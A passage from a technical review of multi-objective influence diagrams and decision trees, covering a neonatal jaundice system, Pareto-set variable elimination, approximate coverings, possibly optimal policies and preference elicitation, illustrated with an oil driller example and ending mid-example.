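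The utilities of the four groups do not add. To find each group's constant, a doctor imagined a guaranteed result with that group at a middle level and the other three at their worst. The doctor then compared it with a gamble that gives the best level on all four groups with probability *q* and the worst level on all four otherwise, and stated the *q* that made the two equally good. Dividing *q* by the utility of the middle level gives the constant. The four constants sum to only 0.43, so the analysts used the multiplicative form, with K = 6.329. A bad result on one group therefore reduces the value of good results on the others.

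These questions are hard to answer accurately. If the middle level means halfway along each scale, the published curves imply that *q* was about 7% for cost and less than 1% for the burden on parents. A doctor who said 2% instead of 1% would have doubled the constant. Doctors also supplied the constant for the parents' burden.

Cost and injuries have the same constant. Because each constant applies to an objective's whole range, going from the worst cost to the best counts as much as going from the worst injuries to the best. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the worst injury levels stand for. If they include permanent brain damage to the baby, the constant for injuries looks much too low.

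Modelling treatment over time was also difficult, because doctors reconsider it every six hours for up to 72 hours, which would require 12 decision nodes. They also follow rules that link these decisions, such as giving no more than two exchange transfusions, each with phototherapy before and after it. The analysts grouped the six-hour steps into longer treatments that mostly obey the rules, which reduced the sequence to five treatment decisions after admission. To limit the number of probabilities, they assumed where possible that several causes of a condition act independently. They reported reductions in this number ranging from 70% to 99.4% in different accounts of the project.

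Even so, the standard solution method would have needed about 3 × 10¹³ megabytes of memory at its peak. *IctNeo system for jaundice management* (Bielza, Gómez-Olmedo and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier version that reduced the memory needed by entering the patient's known data before solving the diagram. This cut the peak from 1.66 × 10¹⁴ stored numbers to 5.35 × 10⁹, but the program had to solve the diagram again for every patient. That version's utility table had 5,400 entries. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 14 million questions, so the doctors could not have filled it in without the independence conditions. The analysts also let the doctors give imprecise answers about weights, as a form of sensitivity analysis.

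*A Graphical Decision-Theoretic Model for Neonatal Jaundice* (Gómez, Bielza and colleagues, 2007) reports a "profound change" in the hospital's practice, with shorter stays and no exchange transfusions for three years. Comparing real cases with the system's proposals also showed that less experienced doctors tended to treat for longer than experts would. The system's builders reported these results from the one hospital it was made for, and other changes in care could have contributed. Building the diagram may have produced some of the benefit, since the doctors came to see jaundice as a much harder problem than they had thought.

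### Screening for bowel cancer

A more recent medical diagram deals with who should have which test for colorectal cancer. Corrales, Ríos Insua and González (2025), in *A decision analysis model for colorectal cancer screening*, combine comfort, costs, complications and information in a multi-attribute utility. They suggest that more personalised strategies replace the age limits many European countries use. *Incentivising Personalised Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2025) describes one such strategy, in which people whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold take a stool-DNA test and have a colonoscopy if it is positive.

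Information is an unusual thing to put in a value node, because a patient wants a test result mainly as a means to possible treatment. If a screening diagram stops before treatment, information is a proxy for the years of life that an early diagnosis may save, and it has the same drawbacks as the driller's emissions.

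## Finding the undominated policies without setting weights

With weighting methods, the driller has to give an exchange rate before anyone has worked out what his policies would achieve. An analyst can instead find every undominated policy first and then ask the driller to choose among them. This choice is more concrete, because he decides whether $2,500 of expected payoff is worth 3.36 more points of expected damage, the actual difference between his two most profitable policies, instead of rating an imaginary swing from 28 points of damage to none. But the analyst has to compute and present the whole set of policies, which can contain thousands in larger problems.

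### Decision trees with several objectives

Haimes, Li and Tulsiani (1990), in *Multiobjective Decision‐Tree Analysis*, applied this idea to decision trees. Their example is a flood warning system meant to reduce both loss of life and property loss, and they count the system's cost as part of the property loss. In an ordinary tree, the analyst works back from the ends of the branches and keeps the best option at each choice. With two objectives there may be no single best option, so the analyst keeps all the undominated ones.

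Haimes and colleagues found that decisions about experiments affect the undominated set in a way that has no equivalent with one objective. The driller's problem shows one way this can happen. Each policy's expected results are written here as a pair, with payoff first and damage second. Without the soundings, the driller has two undominated policies, doing nothing at (0, 0) and drilling at (20, 14.2). If the soundings were free and harmless, he would have three, at (0, 0), (21, 2.78) and (32.5, 7.56), and drilling regardless of the result would no longer be among them. If profit were his only objective, the soundings would just raise his best expected payoff from 20 to 32.5. With two objectives, they change which policies he has to choose between and how many there are. At the soundings' real cost, the undominated set doesn't settle whether to take them, because some of its policies include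 them and others don't.

The flood analysis also used a second measure of risk, the average loss in extreme cases. Haimes and colleagues ran into theoretical difficulties calculating this measure stage by stage and had to make simplifying assumptions. Suppose the driller tests, drills if the result is closed or open, and wants to know his average payoff in the worst fifth of cases, before subtracting the test fee. He hits a dry hole in exactly a fifth of cases, so this average is −70. An analyst who works branch by branch also gets −70 for the worst fifth after a closed result and after an open one, and 0 after a diffuse result, when the driller walks away. Weighting these values by the chance of each result gives −41.3, which makes the policy look much safer than it is.

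A later extension, *Decision Trees with Single and Multiple Interval-Valued Objectives*, covers problems where the analyst knows only upper and lower bounds on the outcomes. The analyst can still work back through the tree with interval arithmetic, but needs extra decision rules because intervals are harder to rank than single numbers.

Diehl and Haimes (2004), in *Influence diagrams with multiple objectives and tradeoff analysis*, extended the approach to influence diagrams. They wanted a method for decision makers who reject the assumptions of utility theory, or for whom constructing a utility function is impractical. Their method requires no information about preferences before the diagram is solved. They also showed how multi-objective diagrams relate to multi-objective trees, so that a decision maker can use both.

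Their diagrams can have only one value node, so that node's table grows as quickly as in a single-objective diagram with one value node. The program solves the diagram by removing nodes and reversing arcs, and it discards dominated results along the way. The decision maker considers tradeoffs only at the end.

### Sets in place of a single best value

Marinescu and colleagues removed the restriction to one value node. Each value node in their multi-objective influence diagram returns a vector with one number per objective, such as (−70, 18) for drilling on dry ground.

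Often neither of two vectors dominates the other, because each is better on a different objective, so the program has to carry a set of vectors wherever an ordinary program would carry a single number. This requires new versions of the three operations in variable elimination. For sets U and V and a probability q:

- **Addition** combines every vector in one set with every vector in the other: U + V = {u + v : u in U, v in V}.
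- **Scaling** multiplies every vector by the probability: q × U = {q × u : u in U}.
- **Choice** pools the two sets and discards the dominated vectors, so max(U, V) contains the undominated members of both.

Adding a set of three vectors to a set of four can give 12 vectors, so the program also prunes after each addition. This is safe because adding the same vector to two others, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change whether one dominates the other. For example, if drilling after a diffuse result is worse on both objectives than walking away, then any complete policy that includes it is worse than the same policy with walking away instead, because the rest of the policy adds the same amounts either way.

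Wilson and Marinescu (2012), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Utilities*, worked out more generally which rules of arithmetic variable elimination needs. For probabilities q₁ and q₂ and values u and v, the main ones are

(1) q₁ × (q₂ × u) = (q₁ × q₂) × u

(2) q₁ × (u + v) = (q₁ × u) + (q₁ × v)

(3) (q₁ + q₂) × u = (q₁ × u) + (q₂ × u)

Addition and scaling must also distribute over the choice operation, so that the program can make a choice before or after adding a value that the choice doesn't affect.

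These rules also apply when the values are pairs of lower and upper bounds, or judgments by several people who disagree about both probabilities and utilities. For instance, the villagers and the driller could each supply their own probability of a dry hole, and the program would find the policies that are undominated when each uses their own figures.

### Why the arithmetic needs random choices

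Rule 3 holds for single vectors but fails for sets. Wilson and Marinescu show this with the set U = {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, where higher is better on both objectives. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.5, the left side is 1 × U, which is U. The right side adds two copies of the halved set, {(0.5, 0), (0, 0.5)}. Taking the first vector from both copies gives (1, 0), taking the second from both gives (0, 1), and taking one of each gives (0.5, 0.5), which is not in U.

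A decision maker can achieve that last vector even though it is not in U. Suppose she sees the result of a fair coin flip before choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If she takes the first on heads and the second on tails, she gets (0.5, 0.5) on average, which neither of the original vectors dominates. Variable elimination will not find this policy. The coin doesn't affect any of the values, so the program never combines it with them and returns only the two original vectors.

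The definition of a correct answer therefore has to allow for such differences. A convex combination of vectors is a weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Two sets are equivalent if, for every convex combination of vectors in either set, some convex combination of vectors in the other is at least as good. Wilson and Marinescu justify this definition by noting that anyone who can follow either of two policies can also choose between them at random, and so achieve any weighted average of the two. Under this definition, the two sides of rule 3 are equivalent, and Wilson and Marinescu prove that variable elimination returns a set equivalent to the true set of undominated vectors.

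This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it allows for choosing between policies at random. If the driller drills untested with probability 0.55 and otherwise does nothing, he gets (11, 7.81) on average. This is better than the (11, 12.78) he gets by testing and drilling only on a closed result. A set that omits that second policy would therefore be equivalent to the full undominated set, although no single policy dominates the omitted one. The omission matters if the driller's company would never let him choose at random.

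### The elimination step by step

The program first removes oil content by averaging the drilling vectors for each seismic result, as in the single-objective case but with two numbers instead of one. It then removes the drilling decision by pooling the vectors for drilling and not drilling and discarding the dominated ones.

| Seismic result | Drill | Do not drill | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | (87.5, 11.6) | (0, 0) | Both |
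| Open | (32.9, 13.7) | (0, 0) | Both |
| Diffuse | (−30.5, 16.2) | (0, 0) | Do not drill |
| No test | (20, 14.2) | (0, 0) | Both |

If profit were the only objective, the program could also have discarded the option of not drilling after a closed or an open result. It has to keep that option here because not drilling causes less damage.

The next variable is the seismic result. If the driller tests, the program multiplies the vectors for each result by its probability (0.24, 0.35 or 0.41) and adds the three sets. Four sums are possible:

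| Drill after | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or open | (21, 2.78) + (11.5, 4.78) | (32.5, 7.56) |
| Closed only | (21, 2.78) + (0, 0) | (21, 2.78) |
| Open only | (0, 0) + (11.5, 4.78) | (11.5, 4.78) |
| Neither | (0, 0) + (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Drilling only after a closed result earns more and does less damage than drilling only after an open one, so the program drops the third row. Finally, it adds (−10, 10) for the soundings to the other three rows and pools them with the two vectors for not testing. Testing and never drilling gives (−10, 10), which is worse on both counts than doing nothing, so it is dropped too, leaving the four policies from the driller's price comparison.

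Ruling out drilling after a diffuse result eliminated four of the driller's ten policies, and the next two stages of pruning eliminated one each. In a problem with many decisions, the early stages can save far more work, because each option they remove would otherwise have combined with everything that comes before it.

The program also has to store which choices produced each vector, because taking any surviving option at each point can produce a dominated policy. For example, drilling after an open result and walking away after a closed one both survived the first pruning, but a policy that combines them gives (1.5, 14.78), which is dominated.

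### How large the sets become

Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated diagrams. Each variable had two states, and each value node depended on three variables and returned random numbers between 1 and 30 for every objective. They generated 20 diagrams of each size and ran the program for up to 20 minutes on each, using a computer with 4 GB of memory.

With 25 chance variables, five decisions and two objectives, the program solved 12 of the 20 diagrams and found about 3,660 undominated vectors on average. With three objectives, it solved only two diagrams. With 35 chance variables and five objectives, it solved none.

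The diagrams were not especially large. In the class with 25 chance variables and two objectives, the largest table covered roughly 11 two-state variables and had a couple of thousand entries. An ordinary program stores one number in each entry and would handle this easily. The multi-objective program stores a set of vectors in each entry, and adding two sets of 3,600 vectors produces about 13 million sums to compare. The modeler can estimate the size of the tables in advance from the graph, but has no easy way to predict the size of the sets.

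The averages cover only the diagrams that the program solved, so they probably understate the problem. When the number of chance variables rose from 25 to 35, the average number of vectors fell from about 3,660 to about 2,100, most likely because the program ran out of time or memory on the diagrams with the largest sets. The number of vectors also varied widely within a class. Half of the solved diagrams with 25 chance variables and two objectives had no more than about 1,620 vectors. In an earlier experiment with three objectives and the same numbers of variables, Wilson and Marinescu's program took about 15 minutes per diagram and found about 25,000 vectors on average.

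Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2017), in *Multi-Objective Influence Diagrams with Possibly Optimal Policies*, conclude that in most practical situations the undominated set is often too large to be meaningful to the decision maker. This is plausible, but random diagrams are limited evidence for it. In a real problem, one option may be good or bad on several objectives at once, as with dry ground for the driller, which makes it easier for one policy to dominate another. Objectives that conflict more strongly than random numbers do would make it harder.

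One system in Wilson and Marinescu's framework avoids this growth by recording only the sign and order of magnitude of each probability and value. Any finite set then has an equivalent with at most two members. A program for this system solved diagrams with 50 chance variables, five decisions and a single value node in less than a minute. But the system may not distinguish between two policies whose payoffs differ by a factor of two.

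### Covering the set with fewer policies

Few decision makers would want to read through 3,660 policies, many of them almost the same. Marinescu and colleagues therefore also compute an approximate covering, which is a smaller set that contains a close substitute for every policy. It requires positive numbers for which higher is better. A vector u covers v with tolerance ε if

(1 + ε) × u ≥ v on every objective

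A set is an ε-covering if, for every achievable vector, it has a member that covers that vector. With a tolerance of 0.3, if some policy scores (26, 26), then the covering includes one that scores at least (20, 20). So whichever policy the decision maker would have preferred, the covering includes one that scores at most about 23% lower on any objective.

To build a covering, the program divides the space of vectors into a grid whose lines are at powers of 1 + ε, and keeps one vector from each cell. It then discards cells that other cells dominate. For example, neither of (3.1, 2.9) and (3, 3.05) dominates the other, but when ε = 0.1 they fall into the same cell, so the program keeps only one.

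Errors would build up if the program used the full tolerance each time it removed a variable. If u covers v and v covers w, each within a factor of 1 + ε, then u is only guaranteed to cover w within a factor of (1 + ε)². The program therefore divides the tolerance among the *t* variables, using a factor of (1 + ε)^(1/*t*) at each step so that the factors multiply to 1 + ε. For a diagram with 30 variables and a total tolerance of 0.3, this allows an error of about 0.9% per step. Marinescu and colleagues prove that the final result is always a valid covering.

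The table below compares the exact method with coverings at two tolerances. Each cell gives the number of diagrams solved out of 20 and the average number of vectors for the solved diagrams.

| Chance variables, decisions, objectives | Exact | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 5, 2 | 16; 3,601 | 20; 87 | 20; 18 |
| 25, 5, 2 | 12; 3,663 | 20; 157 | 20; 24 |
| 55, 5, 2 | 5; 8,227 | 20; 80 | 20; 10 |
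| 25, 10, 2 | 1; 688 | 19; 186 | 20; 42 |
| 15, 5, 3 | 13; 3,827 | 17; 7,220 | 19; 470 |
| 35, 5, 5 | 0 | 1; 636 | 6; 21 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1; 429 |

Coverings work very well with two objectives. In the class with 25 chance variables and five decisions, a tolerance of 0.3 let the program solve all 20 diagrams in an average of 0.17 seconds and left about 24 vectors. Coverings help much less with five objectives, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of objectives. At a tolerance of 0.3, scores between 1 and 100 need about 18 levels per objective, which makes 324 cells for two objectives and about 1.9 million for five. The program uses a finer grid, which has many more cells.

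The program can solve fewer diagrams with a very small tolerance than with none. For diagrams with 15 chance variables, five decisions and three objectives, it solved 13 exactly but only eight with a tolerance of 0.01. A likely reason is that the program has to maintain the grid even though few vectors share a cell, since dividing 0.01 among 20 variables leaves only about 0.05% per step.

The tolerance is a percentage, so its meaning depends on where each scale starts. The driller's payoffs can be negative, and he wants less damage, so the modeler has to convert his figures first. Adding 80 to each payoff and subtracting each damage figure from 28 makes every possible outcome zero or more. Doing nothing then scores (80, 28), and his most profitable policy scores (102.5, 10.44). Since 1.3 × 80 is 104, doing nothing covers all of his policies at a tolerance of 0.3. A valid covering could therefore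 include only doing nothing and leave out the policy that could earn him $22,500. The modeler should first decide what difference in dollars the driller is willing to ignore, and then choose a tolerance small enough that the covering doesn't ignore a larger one.

### What averages leave out

All these methods compare policies by their expected result on each objective. Suppose a public agency's two objectives are the incomes of two villages. One policy gives each village 5 for certain. Another gives 10 to one village and nothing to the other, with each village equally likely to receive the 10. Both policies have the expected vector (5, 5), so these methods rank them equally. An official who judges each outcome by the income of the poorer village would value the first policy at 5 and the second at 0.

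The official can't correct this by choosing carefully from the final set, because the policy she wants may no longer be in it. If the safe policy gave each village 4.9 instead of 5, the gamble would dominate it on average, and the program would discard the safe policy even though she would still much prefer it.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the condition under which the undominated set is sufficient. If the decision maker would rank policies by a rule that always rewards a higher average on any objective, a policy outside the set can never be the best, even if that rule is unknown. The official's rule doesn't meet this condition because it depends on each outcome, not on the averages. She could use the set if she instead judged policies by the lower of the two villages' average incomes. But a dominated policy could then tie for best, because that rule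 doesn't reward every improvement. For example, averages of (5, 5) and (5, 8) would both score 5.

Solving the diagram before asking about preferences still requires some assumptions about them. Diehl and Haimes offer this approach to people who reject the assumptions of utility theory, but anyone who compares expected payoffs treats an even chance of 0 or 100 as being as good as a certain 50. The modeler can account for caution about one objective by putting utilities instead of dollars in its value nodes, as long as that objective's total utility is still a sum over those nodes. Preferences about combinations of objectives are harder to include because the program would have to apply them to each outcome before taking averages, so the modeler would have to ask about them before solving.

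Sometimes the modeler can add an objective for something the averages leave out. Suppose the driller also wants to avoid dry holes to protect his reputation, apart from the money and the damage. The drilling node can then return a third number, 1 for a dry hole and 0 otherwise, whose average is the probability of a dry hole.

| Policy | Payoff | Damage | Chance of a dry hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 | 17.56 | 0.20 |
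| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.20 | 0.50 |
| Test, drill only if closed | 11 | 12.78 | 0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same four policies are undominated, but the third, testing and drilling only on a closed result, is now a stronger candidate. The random choice between drilling untested and doing nothing beat it on payoff and damage, but has a 0.275 chance of a dry hole, compared with 0.05 for the third policy. If a point of damage costs the driller $300 and a dry hole costs him $100,000 in lost reputation, the third policy is his best. It scores $2,170, doing nothing scores 0, and the other two score less than 0.

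### Repeated searches and newer software

A modeler can also look for undominated policies with ordinary single-objective software, by solving the diagram several times at different prices. For the driller with two objectives, the search could go as follows:

1. The modeler maximises payoff alone, which gives (22.5, 17.56), and then minimises damage alone, which gives (0, 0).
2. These two policies are equally good at a price of 22.5 / 17.56, or about $1,280 per point. Solving the diagram at that price gives a better policy, drilling without testing.
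3. The new policy ties with the first at about $740 per point and with the second at about $1,410. Solving the diagram at these two prices gives nothing new, so the search ends.

Five ordinary solutions have found three of the four undominated policies. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025), a paper on a software package for multi-objective optimisation, calls an undominated result "supported" if it is optimal for some set of positive weights. The missing policy, testing and drilling only on a closed result, is not supported, so it can't be found by changing the price. By 2015, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek had developed a repeated search of this kind for sequential decisions in which the decision maker sees only part of the situation. Their method reuses results from earlier rounds, which saves time when each solution takes a long time to compute.

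*Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) finds the remaining undominated policies by turning the diagram into an integer program and adding a constraint after each solution to exclude the policies already found. The newer formulation by Terho and colleagues maximises a single expected utility, so a modeler using it unmodified would have to run it once for each set of weights.

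Programs also treat ties differently. Some return every policy with an undominated result, while others return only one policy for each result. One policy per result is enough if the listed objectives are all that matter. But if two policies have the same payoff and damage and one of them needs fewer trucks, the driller might want to know about both.

In 2017 Marinescu and colleagues returned to variable elimination with a more general algorithm called MOVE, in which the modeler can choose the rule for pruning. Two details make it different from their 2012 method. It averages each value table separately when it removes a chance variable, instead of merging them first, and it can use any pruning rule that satisfies certain conditions. Writing OPT(A) for the vectors that the rule keeps from a set A, the central conditions are

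OPT(A ∪ B) = OPT(OPT(A) ∪ OPT(B))

OPT(A + B) = OPT(OPT(A) + OPT(B))

and a similar one for scaling. They ensure that pruning at every step gives the same result as pruning once at the end.

Some reasonable rules fail these conditions. Suppose the official wants the program to keep whichever vector has the higher minimum, so that the villages' average incomes are balanced. She is choosing between (10, 0) and (4, 4), and a separate grant will later add (0, 10). If the program prunes before adding the grant, it keeps (4, 4), which becomes (4, 14). But (10, 0) would have become (10, 10), which is better by her rule. She should therefore apply the rule only to the final set.

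Ordinary dominance satisfies the conditions. So does a rule that keeps only the vectors that are best under at least one set of weights the decision maker has not ruled out. The second rule usually leaves far fewer policies.

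## Using partial statements about acceptable tradeoffs

A driller who can't name an exchange rate can often still rule some out. Suppose he is sure he would rather gain $3,000 with no damage than $6,000 with 4 points of damage. He would then give up $3,000 to avoid 4 points, so avoiding each point is worth at least $750 to him. This eliminates his most profitable policy, testing and then drilling if the result is closed or open, which gives (22.5, 17.56), because it beats drilling without a test only at prices below about $744 per point. Three of his four undominated policies remain.

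### Deducing preferences from a few answers

Marinescu and colleagues give a general rule for such deductions. Write damage as a negative number, so that higher is better on every objective, and suppose the decision maker has said that he prefers u₁ to v₁, u₂ to v₂, and so on up to u_k and v_k. It follows that u is at least as good as v for him if and only if there are numbers q₁, …, q_k, none of them negative, such that

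u − v ≥ q₁(u₁ − v₁) + q₂(u₂ − v₂) + … + q_k(u_k − v_k)

on every objective. The differences that meet this condition form a convex cone, which is a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. To test whether u − v lies in the cone, the program solves a small linear program, with one unknown for each statement and one inequality for each objective.

The driller's statement gives the difference (3, 0) − (6, −4) = (−3, 4). Replacing his most profitable policy with drilling untested changes his results by (−2.5, 3.36), so the program looks for a q with −2.5 ≥ −3q and 3.36 ≥ 4q. Any q between 0.833 and 0.84 works. If he had said only that a point was worth at least $700, no q would have worked, and all four policies would have remained.

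The rule assumes that doing better on an objective is never worse overall, and that a preference survives multiplying both vectors by the same positive number or adding the same vector to both. Together, these conditions require the price per point to be the same everywhere. They fail for the driller with an interaction between payoff and damage. His price ranged from about $590 to $1,580 depending on the outcome he started from, so he would agree with the statement in some situations and reject it in others.

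A modeler can reach the same conclusions by assuming that the decision maker uses a weighted sum with unknown weights, and accepting a preference only if it holds for every set of weights that fits the decision maker's statements. Razak (2014) proves this equivalence in *Reasoning with Imprecise Trade-offs in Decision Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* and uses it to test preferences faster. His program finds the extreme sets of weights that the statements allow, then compares two vectors by their scores at those extremes. In his experiments on influence diagrams with three and five objectives, this was almost ten times as fast as solving a linear program for each comparison.

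For the driller, the extremes are the lowest and highest prices he allows for a point of damage. To find an upper limit, Marinescu and colleagues suggest asking whether he would drill if he knew the hole was wet. If he says yes, he prefers a payoff of $50,000 with 12 points of damage to no payoff and no damage, so a point is worth at most $50,000 / 12, or about $4,167. The table gives each policy's score in thousands of dollars, calculated as payoff minus price times damage.

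| Policy | Score at $750 | Score at $4,167 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, drill if closed or open | 9.33 | −50.67 |
| Drill without testing | 9.35 | −39.17 |
| Test, drill only if closed | 1.42 | −42.25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each policy's score changes linearly with the price, so a policy that scores higher than another at both ends of the price range also scores higher everywhere between them. Drilling without testing therefore beats both policies that include the soundings, which leaves the driller with two policies. The program can also use the statements during variable elimination. After a closed result, for instance, walking away beats drilling only if the price is above about $7,550, so the program can discard walking away as soon as it eliminates the drilling decision.

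*Influence diagrams with super value nodes involving imprecise information* (López-Díaz and Rodríguez-Muñiz, 2007) instead allows imprecise utilities in diagrams with combining nodes. It uses fuzzy random variables, which can represent vague quantities as well as exact ones. This suits a driller who is unsure how good an outcome is, but a range that comes from an uncertain exchange rate needs care. With a price between $750 and $4,167, drilling untested scores between −39.17 and 9.35, and testing first scores between −50.67 and 9.33. Drilling untested is better at every price in the range, but a program that kept only the score ranges couldn't determine this because they overlap almost entirely.

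### Policies that are never the best choice

Suppose the driller has made only his first statement, that a point is worth at least $750. The strategy of testing, then drilling only if the result is closed, remains undominated because neither drilling without a test nor doing nothing is better at every dollar value per point that he allows.

He can still discard it, because at every price at least one of those two policies is better. Marinescu and colleagues call a policy possibly optimal if it is best under at least one set of weights that fits the decision maker's statements. Only drilling without testing and doing nothing meet this condition. For example, drilling without testing is best at $1,000 per point, and doing nothing is best at $1,500.

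A random choice between the other two policies can beat the discarded one. For example, drilling untested with probability 0.9 and otherwise doing nothing gives (18, 12.78), which is $7,000 more than the discarded policy for the same expected damage. More generally, if a policy is not possibly optimal, some random choice among the others beats it under every allowed set of weights. If the driller ranks policies by a weighted sum of their average results, at least one policy in the random choice scores as well as the random choice or better, so he can pick that policy instead of randomizing.

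Discarding policies that are not possibly optimal can remove the one a decision maker wants if they don't use a weighted sum. The earlier compromise, which scored 65 on all three objectives, is not possibly optimal because a random choice among its three rivals averages 66⅔ on each. But the random choice always fails completely on one objective, and a decision maker who can't accept that should keep the compromise.

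To check whether a vector is possibly optimal, the program looks for weights that fit the statements and give the vector at least as high a score as every other vector in the set. This takes longer than comparing two vectors, but it can remove a vector that no single other vector dominates.

The idea is closely related to the convex coverage set, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek introduced in 2013 for problems in which several agents coordinate their choices. A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every possible set of weights, but it can leave out some possibly optimal policies when there are ties. Suppose the driller could sell half of the site and drill it untested with a partner, for half the payoff and half the damage, or (10, 7.1). At about $1,410 per point, this policy ties with drilling alone and with doing nothing, and at any other price one of those two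 is better. The policy is therefore possibly optimal, but a coverage set can leave it out because one of the other two is always at least as good.

### How far a few statements reduce the set

In their 2012 experiments, Marinescu and colleagues generated 10 random diagrams of each size and solved each one with 10 sets of random tradeoffs. For diagrams with 55 chance variables, five decisions and two objectives, a single tradeoff reduced the average number of undominated vectors from 10,422 to 268. Adding a second tradeoff in the opposite direction, so that the exchange rate had both a lower and an upper limit, reduced the average to 90 and the median to 2.

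These averages cover different diagrams. Within the limits on time and memory, the program solved 4 of the 10 diagrams without tradeoffs and completed 41 of the 100 runs with one tradeoff. The first average leaves out the six hardest diagrams, while the second includes any of them that a tradeoff made solvable.

A 2017 study compared undominated and possibly optimal sets on 100 diagrams of each size, using the same random tradeoffs for both. Each table cell gives the number of diagrams solved and the average and median number of vectors.

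| Chance variables, decisions, objectives | Undominated | Possibly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 5, 3 | 98; 224; 1 | 98; 52; 1 |
| 55, 5, 2 | 94; 136; 1 | 97; 8; 1 |
| 25, 5, 5 | 95; 155; 4 | 97; 14; 4 |
| 25, 10, 2 | 85; 15; 1 | 91; 26; 1 |
| 35, 10, 5 | 33; 553; 16 | 42; 40; 17 |

With 25 chance variables, five decisions and five objectives, the average set size fell from 155 to 14. The median was 4 for both rules, so the stricter rule made little difference in a typical diagram. It mainly shrank the few very large sets, which is still useful because nobody could read through them. The possibly optimal sets in the fourth row look larger, most likely because their average includes several harder diagrams that the program couldn't solve by ordinary dominance.

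The random tradeoffs were also quite informative. The five-objective diagrams came with 15 statements, although four exact exchange rates would fix all the weights. Twelve of the statements formed pairs, each setting an upper and a lower limit on the rate between two objectives, with the upper limit at most 10 times the lower. If the generator spread the strength of these limits evenly, more than half of the pairs fixed the rate to within a factor of two. A real decision maker may be much vaguer, and vague statements may remove nothing from the set, as the driller's would have at $700. The experiments show that tradeoffs can shrink the set greatly, but not how much a particular person's answers will help.

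### Choosing the next question

The driller's two statements put his price for a point of damage between $750 and $4,167, which leaves him to choose between drilling untested and doing nothing. His best policy changes at $1,410 a point, so the modeler can ask whether he would accept 14.2 points of damage for $20,000, which is about that price. Either answer identifies the best policy. Asking whether a point is worth more than about $2,460 would halve the range, but if he said no, the best policy would still be unknown.

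A modeler can find such questions by calculating regret. A policy's maximum regret is the most the decision maker could lose by choosing it instead of the best policy, over all the preferences he might have. Drilling untested could cost the driller $39,170 if his price is $4,167. Doing nothing could cost him $9,350 if his price is $750. A modeler who had to stop here and wanted to limit the worst loss would advise him to do nothing. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) points out that this approach can guarantee a bound on the quality of the chosen solution.

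*UCP-Networks* (2013) proposes choosing each question to reduce the smallest maximum regret, while accounting for the burden on the user. In an older method, imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory, users state more preferences until one option dominates the rest. This method generally has no procedure for generating the questions automatically, or for choosing an option if none ever dominates.

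*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tests two questioning strategies on problems in which each decision affects the situation faced at the next. The first halves the largest gap in what the program knows about the decision maker's values, and the second uses the current solution to choose what to ask. The second reduced regret faster while leaving much of the decision maker's preferences unknown. The first has the advantage that the program needs to compute regret only to decide when to stop, not to choose questions.

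With many objectives, the weights that fit the decision maker's answers form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each new answer cuts part of it away. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the standard way to choose the cut. The modeler looks for two options, neither better on every objective, whose comparison divides the region roughly in half through its center and across its longest direction. This usually works well, but nobody had proved that the region shrinks to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the region long and thin. Wei and colleagues instead choose a round of cuts at right angles to each other, then build questions that produce those cuts. They prove that the region's width shrinks at a steady rate from one round to the next.

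The same approach can locate a utility curve for a single objective, such as a cautious driller's curve for money. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), each question compares a guaranteed amount with a gamble between two other amounts, and the method picks the gamble whose cut passes closest to the center of the remaining possibilities.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tested a combined method with people who compared pairs of results for the whole US heart transplant system. The results covered six objectives, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. The program first asked up to 30 questions that cut the region of possible weights. It then eliminated weights that could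 no longer be right from a list of candidates until it reached a target accuracy. In simulations, this took fewer questions than cutting alone, which needed up to about 50. Random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250.

The 26 participants answered an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74). The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to 10 new random questions each, or 91.2% if near ties counted as correct. Among the 13 people who explained their answers in writing, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. These results modestly support using a weighted sum. The participants came from academic communities. The researchers also excluded people who gave up, which happened after about eight questions on average, so patient people are probably overrepresented in the sample.

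Zilberstein and colleagues needed accurate weights because the available policies may change with donor supply and medical practice. A modeler who has already solved the diagram can stop asking questions much sooner, as with the driller's three questions. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes the usual stopping rule for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, which is to ask until all the weights still consistent with the answers lead to the same solution. Benabbou and Perny (2015) ask the questions during the search, so the program doesn't have to list every candidate first.

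Other methods attach probabilities to the possible weights. If every price between $750 and $4,167 is equally likely, drilling untested has only a 0.19 probability of being the driller's best choice. If he answers no more questions, he should do nothing. Answering the deciding question would raise his expected score by about $900, much less than the worst-case loss of $9,350. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) suggests a similar check for engineering design, where more questions may be worthwhile if the best design varies widely across the likely preferences. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several questions ahead, searching possible sequences of answers to find the questions that should reduce uncertainty most.

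### When answers contradict each other

Suppose the driller, who has said that a point is worth at least $750, later says that he would accept 10 points of damage for $7,000. This puts his price at no more than $700. His two statements give the differences (−3, 4) and (7, −10), and the rule lets the program add any multiples of them:

7 × (−3, 4) + 3 × (7, −10) = (0, −2)

10 × (−3, 4) + 4 × (7, −10) = (−2, 0)

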